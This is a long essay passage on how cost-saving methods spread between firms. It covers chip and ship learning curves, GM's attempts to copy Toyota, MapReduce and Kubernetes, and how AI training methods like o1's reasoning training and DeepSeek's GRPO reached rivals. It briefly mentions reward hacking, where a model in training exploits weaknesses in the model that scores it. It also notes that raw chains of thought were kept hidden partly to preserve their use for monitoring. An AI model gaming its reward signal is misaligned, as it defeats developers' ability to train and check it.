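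A firm gains little from keeping a new process to itself when its local rivals supply only a small part of the market, because lowering their costs barely changes the price. It also gains little while much of the industry still uses the old method, because the price has to cover that method's costs, so several firms can use the new process and all keep a saving. Adoption often took a decade or more, so this could last a long time. Many ironmakers in Cleveland had another reason to share because they also owned local ore, which became more valuable as smelting got cheaper. Secrecy would have been difficult anyway because engineers moved between firms.

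Trading know-how makes less sense for a firm that is far ahead, because its rivals have little to offer in return. It also makes less sense for small improvements that a rival could easily find on its own, although a firm loses little by giving those away.

### Followers that were better at copying

The imitation lag also depends on how well the imitator uses outside knowledge. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* compared how quickly and cheaply firms in the two countries developed new products and processes, partly using 30 matched pairs of firms. Japanese firms tended to be faster and spend less when the technology came from outside the firm, but they seemed to have no advantage when it came from their own laboratories.

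Japanese firms also put much more emphasis in their spending on tooling, equipment and manufacturing facilities, while American firms put more on marketing start-up. Japanese applied research focused more on processes, and in robotics the Japanese lead seemed to grow as a project moved from research towards the market. This suggests that Japanese firms were especially good at the later steps of imitation, where a firm turns a known idea into something it can make reliably. If so, some firms can copy a process much sooner than the averages suggest, and the innovator's lead depends partly on which firms are copying it.

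The size of the Japanese advantage is less certain. Japanese firms estimated the gap in development time at about 18%, while American firms estimated it at about 6%. Mansfield asked both groups about the same comparison, so at least one group's estimates must have been far off.

### What the samples leave out

The 1985 survey has a similar weakness, because firms had to judge when their rivals had learned something, which they could rarely observe. A firm may not notice a leak until a competing product appears, which would make the reported delay too long. It may also overestimate what its rivals understand, which would make the delay too short.

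The data are old, and imitation may have sped up since. Mansfield saw signs of this as early as the 1960s. In that decade, only about 27% of the technologies that American multinationals transferred to their subsidiaries in developed countries were less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978. Secrecy was no obstacle to these transfers within firms, yet they still often took years.

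Mansfield's 1961 study also included only innovations that eventually spread through their industries, so it could not have captured a process that one firm kept entirely secret. It left out techniques that failed or that only a few firms ever found worthwhile, and including them would make imitation look slower and less complete. The study covered only major firms, and larger firms tend to adopt sooner.

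## Learning by doing in chips, ships and cars

Mansfield studied techniques that somebody had developed and could describe. Factories also cut their costs through production experience, as workers find machine settings that spoil fewer parts and engineers fix whatever slows the line. Economists call this learning by doing. Rivals can't learn most of it from a patent, so a lead built this way might last longer than one built on an invention.

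On a learning curve, unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. GAO's *Unit Formulation*, part of a cost guide from the US government's audit office, gives the formula as

Y = AX^b, where b = ln(slope)/ln 2

Y is the cost of the Xth unit, A is the cost of the first, and the slope is the share of the unit cost that remains after cumulative output doubles. With a slope of 80%, the exponent b is about −0.32. The second unit costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64% and the eighth 51%. Economists call this a 20% learning rate.

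To count what a firm learns from its rivals, replace X with the firm's experience, E:

E = own cumulative output + w × rivals' cumulative output

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 a firm learns only from its own production, and at 1 it learns as much from a rival's unit as from one of its own. Spence's θ is the corresponding weight for research spending.

Suppose a leader has made 800 million memory chips and a follower 100 million. A chip costs $10 to make for a firm that has made 100 million, and the learning rate is 20%.

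| Weight on the rival's output | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Follower's extra cost now | Extra cost after each makes 800 million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5.10 | $8.28 | 62% | 16% |
| 0.9 | $4.95 | $5.08 | 3% | 1% |

At a weight of 0.9, the early lead is worth almost nothing. At 0.1, the leader could charge $7 and make nearly $2 on each chip, while the follower would lose more than $1 per chip at that price. The follower would have to sell many chips at a loss before its costs came close to the leader's, and if it cut production instead, the cost gap would grow.

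The last column also shows that a lead shrinks even with very little leakage, as long as the follower keeps producing. The leader needs another 800 million chips to double its output, while the follower needs only 100 million.

### Memory chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated this weight for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. They used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chip. Learning in this industry raises the yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and this can fall below 10% with experience.

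They had no data on the firms' costs, so they inferred them from market shares. Chips of one generation all sell at about the same price, and in their model a firm that sells more at that price must have lower costs:

c = P(1 − s/1.8)

Here P is the price, s is the firm's market share, and 1.8 is the assumed percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. A firm with 18% of the market has a cost equal to 90% of the price, and a firm with 9% has a cost equal to 95%. This cost is what the firm spends to make the chip minus the value of the experience it gains by making it, so a firm may sensibly sell its early chips for less than they cost to make.

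Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output. Firms learned over three times as much from a chip they made themselves as from one a rival made, so rivals' output had a weight of about 0.3. In the example above, this weight would put the follower's cost 33% above the leader's at the start and 10% above it after the extra 800 million chips.

Firms still got much of their experience from rivals, because they had so many. If a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much experience as a firm's own, a firm with a tenth of world output would get nearly three-quarters of its experience from other firms' chips.

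The weight did not differ clearly by country, averaging 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones. Japanese firms learned no faster from their own output than other firms, although some analysts at the time thought they learned faster.

The experience also went out of date. Making one generation of chip helped noticeably with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered the market and five left. Product cycles lasted three to five years, which roughly limits how long a firm could benefit from its experience with any one chip.

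The estimated weight of 0.3 depends on how strongly demand is assumed to respond to price. It falls to about 0.2 if the price elasticity is 1.4 instead of 1.8, and rises to nearly 0.4 if it is 2.2. An alternative method gave weights too imprecise to be of much use. Irwin and Klenow also couldn't tell whether the knowledge spread through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or engineers trading favours. Their model counts a rival's chip as soon as the rival ships it, so it measures how much knowledge spilled over but not how long that took.

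Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found a similar learning rate of about 22% in data from 2004 to 2019, with strong spillovers across borders. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they found that a manufacturer's experience with one technology helped it substantially with others.

Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of the spillover is deliberate. Firms license technology, invest in foreign plants and do research together, and customers who order from manufacturers in several countries carry knowledge between them. Firms can also stop sharing, so the leaders partly choose the weight w. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier.

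This kind of knowledge is hard to move even within one firm. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, chip makers cut costs through deliberate work on yields, not simply through higher volume. Some of what engineers learned while developing a process applied only to the plant where they developed it, so the firm lost that knowledge when it moved the process elsewhere.

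### Wartime shipyards

American shipyards learned quickly during the Second World War. Sixteen of them built Liberty ships, cargo ships of a standard design. According to course materials from the University of Houston, each yard's first ships took more than six months from keel laying to delivery, but by late 1943 a ship took thirty days. Labour productivity rose by about 40% a year for three years.

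Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, used a new data set on wartime shipbuilding to study how much the yards learned from each other. These spillovers contributed significantly to productivity growth, perhaps more than each yard's own experience did. But the effect of one yard's output on another, measured with Spence's θ, was small.

Both can be true because there were many yards. Suppose sixteen yards have each built the same number of ships, and a ship built at another yard adds a tenth as much to a yard's experience as one of its own. The other fifteen yards together then add one and a half times as much as the yard's own ships.

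Thornton and Thompson conclude that spillovers may have distorted the yards' incentives only modestly. In this simple version, that would be true only if the weight on other yards' experience were well below a tenth. At a tenth, fifteen other yards would together gain 1.5 ships' worth of experience from each ship, more than the yard that built it.

Conditions also favoured spillovers. The yards built to a common design for a wartime government, so they had much less to lose from helping each other than firms competing for customers would.

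A steep learning curve doesn't prove that experience caused the savings. Firms also buy better equipment over time, and falling costs can raise cumulative output because cheaper goods sell more. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, argues that direct evidence for learning by whole organisations is more limited than economists tend to assume.

Firms can also lose what they have learned. Benkard found that Lockheed's experience in building the L-1011 TriStar airliner faded over time and carried over only partly from one version of the aircraft to the next. A leader that slows production may therefore lose some of its lead even if rivals learn nothing.

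### What General Motors could see at Toyota

Some of this knowledge is held in the plant more than in its individual workers. In the car factory described in NBER's *Learning by Doing*, average defect rates halved with every tenfold increase in output, or fell about 19% per doubling. When the plant added a second shift, the new workers' defect rates began below the first shift's. Worker absences raised defects only a little.

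Toyota's production system is the best-known case of factory knowledge that rivals could see but not easily copy. Parts arrive just before workers need them, so stocks are small and workers find faulty parts quickly. Any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't fix the problem in time. Teams write down the exact steps of each job and keep revising them. Toyota let competitors tour its factories, and none of these practices was secret by the 1980s.

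General Motors got a much closer look at Toyota's methods than a plant tour could offer. In 1984 the two companies started a joint plant, NUMMI, in a Fremont, California, factory that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota managed production. The plant hired most of its first workers from the old GM workforce and sent several hundred of them to Japan for training.

Toyota's production system worked at NUMMI within about three years. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that GM's factory in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours of labour to assemble a car, Toyota's Takaoka plant 16, and NUMMI 19. NUMMI's cars had about as few defects as Takaoka's.

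So Toyota could transfer its process to an American plant with American workers, yet GM's attempt to spread it from NUMMI to the rest of the company stalled. GM's Van Nuys plant, also in California, adopted teams in the late 1980s, but many workers and managers resisted and the results were disappointing.

Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who has written several books on Toyota, told the radio programme *This American Life* in 2010 that a GM vice president had ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. This would have copied the cords and the parts racks, but not the NUMMI practice of a team leader coming over to help when somebody pulled a cord.

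Helper and Henderson, in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (2014), attribute much of the difficulty to such informal understandings. Workers will stop the line only if past experience suggests that nobody will punish them, and will suggest a faster method only if they believe no colleague will lose a job as a result. GM had to overcome decades of bad labour relations before workers could plausibly believe either.

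The plants also depended on people outside them. Ernie Schaefer, who managed Van Nuys, told the same programme that visitors to NUMMI couldn't see the system that supported it. When parts didn't fit at Van Nuys, he got little help from the engineers and suppliers responsible for them.

GM did better with a new plant than with its existing ones. The plant it opened in Eisenach, in eastern Germany, in 1992 quickly became one of the most productive in Europe, with the help of managers who had worked at GM's joint ventures with Japanese carmakers. GM's older American plants took far longer to improve, and its assembly hours came close to Toyota's only in the 2000s, around twenty years after NUMMI opened. The rivals Mansfield studied typically learned the details of an innovation in a year or so. GM took much longer even though it owned half of NUMMI.

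Joint plants can work better than this. Goldberg (2024) credits joint ventures with more advanced foreign carmakers for much of the progress of China's car industry. The Chinese firms may have had an easier time because they had fewer old factories and habits to change. NUMMI is also famous partly because GM was so slow, so it is better treated as an example of a long lag than as a typical one.

### Why followers need research of their own

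Cohen and Levinthal explained why some firms gain so little from what they can see. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they argued that research does two jobs. It produces innovations, and it teaches a firm enough to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Their model adds a term to Spence's:

z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here z is the firm's know-how, M is its own research, S is its rivals' research, θ is again the share that leaks, and T is knowledge from outside the industry. The new term, γ, is absorptive capacity, the share of the available knowledge that the firm can use, which rises with the firm's own research.

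Suppose, ignoring T, that a follower's rivals spend $10 billion on research in total and half of it leaks. The follower spends $1 billion and can use 60% of what leaks, so its know-how is worth 1 + 0.6 × 5, or $4 billion. If it halves its research budget and its absorptive capacity drops to 40%, its know-how falls to 0.5 + 0.4 × 5, or $2.5 billion. The firm has saved $0.5 billion and lost $1.5 billion of know-how, $1 billion of which came from its rivals.

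The size of the loss depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. If a competent engineer can pick it up from a paper, γ barely changes and the follower can cut its research fairly safely. If the knowledge is tacit or tied to one company's equipment, the cut causes a much larger loss.

In this model, leakage can even increase an industry's research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe the resulting research as complementary, meaning that one firm's research makes another's more worthwhile. Cohen and Levinthal's regressions supported a narrower claim, that the ease and character of learning affect how much firms spend on research. The regressions don't directly show that any particular firm copied faster because it did more research.

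In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal warned that a firm that stops investing in research in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it no longer knows enough to recognise which new developments matter. Hiring experts helps, but they still have to learn the firm's own equipment, routines and people.

### Which AI gains are like these

The Muon optimizer is close to the formula end. Its central rule and Moonshot AI's fixes for larger models are short and public, so other developers can use them without repeating most of the experiments. This corresponds to a weight near 1.

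Running a very large training cluster looks more like running a chip plant. Meta has published accounts of two large training runs. In 2022 its researchers released OPT-175B, a language model trained on 992 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. Over about two months they restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, unexpected interruptions occurred about every three hours, mostly because of hardware. Only three of them needed significant manual work, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

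Meta had become much better at keeping a run going, even at sixteen times the scale. Two runs are too few to establish a learning curve, and between them Meta had also moved to newer chips and put a lot of engineering into its software. A competitor can learn from both accounts which failures to expect, but it still has to build its own tools to detect them and train people to handle the ones the tools miss.

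Suppliers probably raise the weight among AI developers too, as Goldberg and colleagues suspect they do in chip making. Nvidia sells GPUs to most leading developers and publishes software for training on them. Cloud companies run clusters for several developers at once, so a developer that rents a cluster benefits from some of this experience. New generations of GPUs may also make part of the old experience obsolete, as new generations of DRAM did. There are no published estimates of either effect.

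Developers that put AI into physical machines can also learn from deploying them. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models robotics firms that learn either from their own deployed robots or from a pool of data to which every adopter contributes. In the model, how long sharing lasts depends heavily on the shape of the learning curve, particularly how long extra experience remains useful.

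## How software methods spread between companies

Software is the industry most similar to AI development. Companies write a lot of software for their own use, so a better way of building or running it is a process innovation, and a rival can copy it without building a new factory. Software methods might therefore spread faster than the steel mills and locomotives that Mansfield studied. Google's method for processing large amounts of data did, with a working copy appearing within months of the research paper. But economists have also found that the most productive firms have pulled away from the rest since about 2000, and one of them attributes this mainly to the software that large firms build for themselves.

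### MapReduce and Hadoop

In the early 2000s, Google's engineers often had to process far more data than one machine could handle. The calculations were mostly simple, but the engineers also had to write code to split the data across hundreds of machines and recover when one failed. In February 2003, Jeffrey Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat wrote the first version of MapReduce, a software library that did this automatically.

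An engineer using MapReduce writes only two functions, map and reduce. To count how often each word appears in a billion web pages, the engineer writes a map function that outputs every word on a page with the number 1, and a reduce function that adds up the ones for each word. The library runs the map function on many machines at once, groups the results by word, sends them to the reduce function, and repeats the work of any machine that fails.

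*MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) reports that using the method shrank one part of Google's search indexing program from about 3,800 lines of code to 700. A change that had taken a few months in the old indexing system took a few days in the new one. By late September 2004, Google's engineers had written almost 900 MapReduce programs.

Google published the MapReduce paper in December 2004. ezyang (2012), in a blog post about Dean, reports that some people at Google worried it would help competitors. Google didn't release the code, which relied on the company's own file system and cluster manager. According to The Register's *Google's MapReduce patent* (2010), Google applied for a patent about six months before publishing the paper and received it in January 2010. By then, Yahoo, Facebook and Microsoft's Bing were using an open-source copy.

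That copy came from Nutch, an open-source search engine that Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella were building. According to a Hadoop book from Packt, an earlier Google paper on its file system had helped the Nutch developers design their own. *A Brief History of Apache Hadoop* says they had a working MapReduce in early 2005 and converted Nutch's main programs to it in the middle of that year, while Yahoo (2008) dates the conversion to December. Cutting told InformationWeek's *Hadoop At 10* that it took "one year or so to get up to speed".

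Even then, Nutch ran on only about 20 machines and wasn't stable. Yahoo, Google's rival in search, hired Cutting in January 2006 and gave him a team, and the code became a separate project called Hadoop. In April 2006, Hadoop sorted 1.9 terabytes on 188 machines in 47 hours, or about 0.2 gigabytes per machine per hour. Dean and Ghemawat had sorted a terabyte on roughly 1,700 machines in 15 minutes, or about 2.4 gigabytes per machine per hour. Google ran its test on a mostly idle cluster and knew in advance how the data was distributed, so the real difference was probably smaller than a factor of ten. Still, sixteen months after publication, Hadoop was clearly much slower than Google's system had been in 2004.

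Yahoo closed the gap with a lot of work. By February 2008 it was producing its search index on a Hadoop cluster with 10,000 processor cores. According to *Hadoop Blueprints*, Yahoo put more than 300 person-years into Hadoop and related projects between 2006 and 2011. The paper gave Yahoo a design and evidence that it worked at scale, but Yahoo still had to do most of the engineering.

Google gained less from publishing its methods than one might expect. Other companies built on Hadoop, which became the industry standard, and Google was left with an incompatible system. Rickard argues in *Diseconomies of Scale at Google* that this made it harder for Google to hire and more expensive to keep up with improvements made elsewhere.

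### Borg and Kubernetes

Google kept its cluster manager, Borg, to itself for much longer. Borg decides which machine runs which program and packs many programs onto each machine, so less computing power sits idle and the same work needs fewer machines. An unofficial *History of Kubernetes* dates Borg to around 2003.

In the summer of 2013, a few Google employees proposed building a public version of Borg and giving it away. One of them, Craig McLuckie, recalls in *From Google to the world* (2016) that the pitch to Google's head of technical infrastructure seemed to go badly. Google regarded Borg as one of its most important competitive advantages and didn't talk about it externally. The team eventually got approval and had a prototype within three months. Google announced the result, Kubernetes, in June 2014.

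Google had a new reason to share by then, because it had started renting out its computers to other companies. McLuckie's team noticed that these customers paid for many processors but used very little of their capacity. A public cluster manager could fix that, and Google could sell a service that ran it for them. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Kubernetes Origins with Craig Mcluckie*, Google open-sourced Kubernetes with such a service in mind. Rickard adds that Google wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with Hadoop, where outsiders set the standard and Google's own version didn't fit it.

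Google kept Borg and built Kubernetes as new software, drawing on what its engineers had learned from Borg and its successor, Omega. By July 2016, thousands of organisations were using Kubernetes, and more than 830 contributors had put in 237 person-years of coding. IBM's *The history of Kubernetes* cites an industry report that 71% of Fortune 100 companies use it as their main tool for managing containers, the isolated packages in which many companies run their programs.

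| Event | Date | Time since Google's first use | Time since publication or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google publishes the MapReduce paper | December 2004 | 1 year 10 months | – |
| Nutch has a working copy | Early 2005 | About 2 years | A few months |
| First Hadoop release | April 2006 | 3 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months |
| Yahoo announces a search index built with Hadoop | February 2008 | 5 years | 3 years 2 months |
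| Yahoo, Facebook and Bing all use Hadoop | By February 2010 | 7 years or less | 5 years 2 months or less |
| Google releases Kubernetes | June 2014 | About 11 years | – |
| Thousands of organisations use Kubernetes | By July 2016 | About 13 years | 2 years 1 month or less |

Most of the delay in MapReduce's spread came after Google published the method, while Yahoo rebuilt it, whereas most of the delay for Borg came before Google released anything. Kubernetes spread quickly after its release because companies got working code and didn't have to write their own from a paper.

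Eleven years is an upper limit on Google's head start, because Docker, a popular tool for running containers, already existed outside Google when McLuckie's team made its pitch, and other large companies may have built private equivalents of Borg. If none did, and the yearly saving stayed constant, the earlier formula with a 10% discount rate implies that Google captured about 67% of what Borg would have been worth if nobody had copied it. The same calculation gives 39% for the five years before Yahoo's announcement.

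### Software that large firms build for themselves

Many companies write software that they never publish or sell. *Information Technology and Industry Concentration* (Bessen, 2017) tested whether this helps the largest firms pull ahead. Bessen couldn't observe the software, so he used the share of an industry's hours worked by software developers and similar staff as a proxy. A retailer that builds its own logistics system needs developers, but a restaurant that buys a standard payment system doesn't. The sample had 730 observations of American industries in 2002, 2007 and 2012, and excluded industries that make information technology.

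On average, these staff worked 2.2% of an industry's hours. At that level, Bessen's estimates imply that the four largest firms have about 4.2 percentage points more of their industry's sales than they would with no such staff. Bessen also found that the top four firms in these industries had larger plants, higher sales per employee, and a larger advantage over other firms. Mergers explained little of the rise in concentration.

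Concentrated industries might hire more developers, so Bessen also used the share of workers in sedentary jobs according to 1977 job descriptions, which predate computers in most industries. Desk work is easier to computerise, so this share predicts later software use. The estimates were similar. In 1977, manufacturing industries with more desk work were no more concentrated than others, which suggests that the link appeared only with computers. Bessen concedes that another cause could explain the result if its influence grew along with computer use after 1980. The published version, *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen 2020), attributes most of the growth in concentration to firms' own software, on which they spend about $250 billion a year.

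Bessen (2023), in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, links slower diffusion to leading firms holding their positions for longer. A firm in its industry's top four is about half as likely to drop out of that group as such a firm was in 2000. For banks, the chance of dropping out within four years fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% in the 2010s. Firms also grew only half as fast after 2000 as equally productive firms had in the 1980s and 1990s. Bessen thinks rivals struggle to copy the leaders' systems because these combine software with hardware, data and new ways of organising work. Walmart's systems, for instance, manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock as demand changes.

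A leader can stay ahead even when its rivals know everything it knows. Bessen notes that large banks have made it hard for customers to transfer their data to newer financial firms, which would protect the banks even against a rival with identical software. Larger firms can also spread the cost of software more widely. A system that costs $100 million to write costs a chain with 5,000 stores $20,000 per store and a chain with 50 stores $2 million per store, whether or not the design is secret. It is hard to separate these effects from slower copying in Bessen's data. A reviewer in the New York Journal of Books also objects that his book, *The New Goliaths*, attributes too many of America's economic problems to one cause.

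### Evidence that diffusion has slowed

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates modeled competition between leaders and followers. In their model, a follower can catch up through its own research or because the leader's knowledge spreads to it. If knowledge has a 20% chance of spreading each year, the leader keeps its head start for an average of five years, which rises to ten years if the chance falls to 10%.

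Akcigit and Ates (2021), in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, explain that slower diffusion could affect a whole economy by leaving more industries with a leader far ahead, which raises concentration. Research also weakens, because firms have the strongest incentive to innovate when a rival is close. When the gap is wide, the leader has little to fear because the follower sees little chance of overtaking it.

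In a second paper, *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), Akcigit and Ates fitted such a model to American data. They compared slower diffusion from leaders to followers with other possible causes of rising concentration and weaker business dynamism, such as changes in taxes and market entry costs. Slower diffusion explained the trends best.

They inferred most of this from how well the model fits, so the result depends on which alternatives they included. A cause outside the model that keeps followers behind, such as customers who can't easily switch, could look like slower diffusion. Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (*Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, 2023) reproduced most of the same trends in a very different model that simulates many individual firms. That makes the explanation more plausible, though the added support still comes from a simulation.

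The result is also hard to reconcile with the estimates by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, which put spillovers at roughly their mid-1980s level. Both could be right if knowledge still moves well between listed companies that do a lot of research but reaches weaker firms more slowly. This pattern would be expected if absorptive capacity now matters more.

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, used company accounts from 24 OECD countries to compare the productivity of frontier firms with that of other firms. They defined frontier firms as the most productive 5% in each industry and year. Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year at frontier firms and 0.6% at others. In services, it grew by about 3.6% and 0.4% a year. Over twelve years, those rates would raise the ratio of frontier firms' productivity to that of other firms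 by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services.

They also estimated how much faster a firm's productivity grows when the firm is further behind the frontier. This catch-up effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, with most of the fall before the 2008 financial crisis. If a typical firm used to close 10% of its gap each year, it would have halved the gap in about six and a half years. At 7%, it would need about nine and a half years.

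Companies enter and leave the top 5% that makes up the frontier every year, but the gap also grew when Andrews and colleagues averaged each firm's productivity over three years. Their American data covers mostly listed companies, and they left out firms with 20 or fewer employees on average. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because a firm that raises its prices looks more productive, but they estimated that higher markups explain less than a third of the widening gap in services. Their measure of productivity also includes management, training and brands, so the gap isn't only in technology.

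Slow copying is not the only possible explanation for the widening gap. In data services, the top 2% of firms pulled away even from other frontier firms. This could happen because digital services cost almost nothing to reproduce and customers flock to the best one, even if its rivals know how it works. The gap also grew more in industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition. An earlier version of the study, reprinted in the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, estimates that the average increase in the gap might have been up to 50% smaller if retail and professional services had deregulated as much as telecommunications. Slow copying probably explains part of the widening, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

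### Why some methods spread and others don't

A paper could convey the core of MapReduce because the idea is short and doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Google. The Nutch developers reproduced it without seeing Google's code. A paper on Walmart's logistics would help a rival much less, because the software works together with Walmart's stores, suppliers and staff. GM struggled to copy Toyota's production system for a similar reason.

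A method also spreads less easily when it needs the owner's data. Any company with enough data and machines can use MapReduce, but a bank's system for deciding which customers to offer credit relies on years of those customers' transactions. A rival that obtained the code would still lack the records that make it accurate. Scale also limits how far a method spreads, since tools for coordinating thousands of machines are of little use to a company with twenty.

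Google could fairly easily have shared Borg much earlier, but it had no reason to, because Borg made its own data centres cheaper to run and it gained nothing if others did the same. Once Google was selling computing power, a common standard brought in customers, outside contributors and engineers who already knew the system. Amazon similarly turned its internal computing platform into AWS, its cloud business. Bessen hopes that more large firms will open their systems for a fee, but points out that they would be trading a known advantage for uncertain revenue. Walmart, for example, would have to earn a lot in fees to make up for helping a competing supermarket.

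The Muon optimizer is more like MapReduce, while an AI developer's research workflow is more like Walmart's logistics, particularly if it relies on records of the developer's past experiments and on software that only its staff and models are trained to use.

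## How methods move between AI developers: papers, staff and released models

Leading AI developers used to publish their methods, as Google did with MapReduce, but now mostly keep them secret, as Google did with Borg. The methods still reach rivals because staff change employers, some developers go on publishing, and everyone else can learn from impressive public results what is worth trying.

### From open papers to withheld details

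In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Three years later OpenAI published the architecture and main training settings of GPT-3 but did not release the trained model. These details saved others some trial and error. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, based the settings of its own smaller model on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for better ones. Even so, Meta's OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3, came out two years after the GPT-3 paper. Meta may have started late, but it also had to write its own training code and keep its cluster running.

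OpenAI stopped publishing such details with GPT-4 in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset make-up and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) on public and licensed data, then refined with human feedback, all of which most competitors could have guessed.

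Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication to the Financial Times, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One current researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today.

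In the earlier example of a training method that saves $2 billion a year, a six-month embargo on the paper would be worth up to about $1 billion if it gave the developer six more months of exclusive use. But the embargo delays only rivals who would have learned the method from the paper.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal log-perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands,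 but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Rivals can learn from these figures that basic training can still produce large gains, and roughly how large, but not how OpenAI achieved them. They also can't easily compare their own results with OpenAI's, because the test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code and developers divide text into tokens differently.

Outside safety evaluators are a newer worry for developers trying to keep methods secret. Anthropic and OpenAI want some control over what evaluators publish because they fear evaluators might pass technology to competitors, according to РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, a Ukrainian news report from October 2026 that draws on Reuters. The companies are considering having their own staff supervise evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several competing laboratories at once. Evaluators with access to two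 developers could carry knowledge between them, much as customers do in the chip industry. The restrictions could also hold back information about risks, which often overlaps with what companies consider secret.

### Working backwards from o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on reasoning tests, four months later, in January 2025 (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*, 2025).

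OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had taught its o1 model to use its chain of thought through large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It also reported that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. These hints told competitors the main method and how much it helped, and gave them good reason to expect further gains from spending more on it.

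Other developers didn't know how OpenAI rewarded the model during training. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the main reason was to keep the chains useful for monitoring the model, and that preventing distillation was secondary.

Outsiders had to guess what rewards OpenAI used to train o1, and many guessed wrong. *O1 Replication Journey*, a progress report from October 2024, describes an academic team's attempt to rebuild o1 with tree search. One model proposed several possible next steps in a solution, a second model scored each step, and a search program kept the promising branches. The team had some reason to try this, because OpenAI had earlier released a large dataset of solutions with a score for every step.

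DeepSeek tried similar ideas and dropped them, for reasons given in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how R1 developed. Scoring each step requires defining what a step is, which is hard outside tidy problems, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct. The model being trained also learns to exploit weaknesses in the model that scores it (reward hacking). Tree search failed partly because DeepSeek found it hard to train the model that estimates how promising each partial solution is.

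DeepSeek ended up with a simpler method, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a program checked whether the answer was right. The reasoning before the answer was not scored. For coding problems, the program ran the code against test cases.

DeepSeek turned these checks into training with GRPO, its own reinforcement learning method. The model answers each question several times, and each answer's reward r is compared with the rest of the group:

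A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, trains a separate model to predict rewards, usually about as large as the model that answers the questions. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

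DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1 in September, so it already had a suitable method. It apparently gained evidence from o1 that the method was worth running at a much larger scale. Outsiders don't know when DeepSeek started work on R1, though. If it started before o1 was announced, R1 took more than four months, and o1 may have changed DeepSeek's plans only a little.

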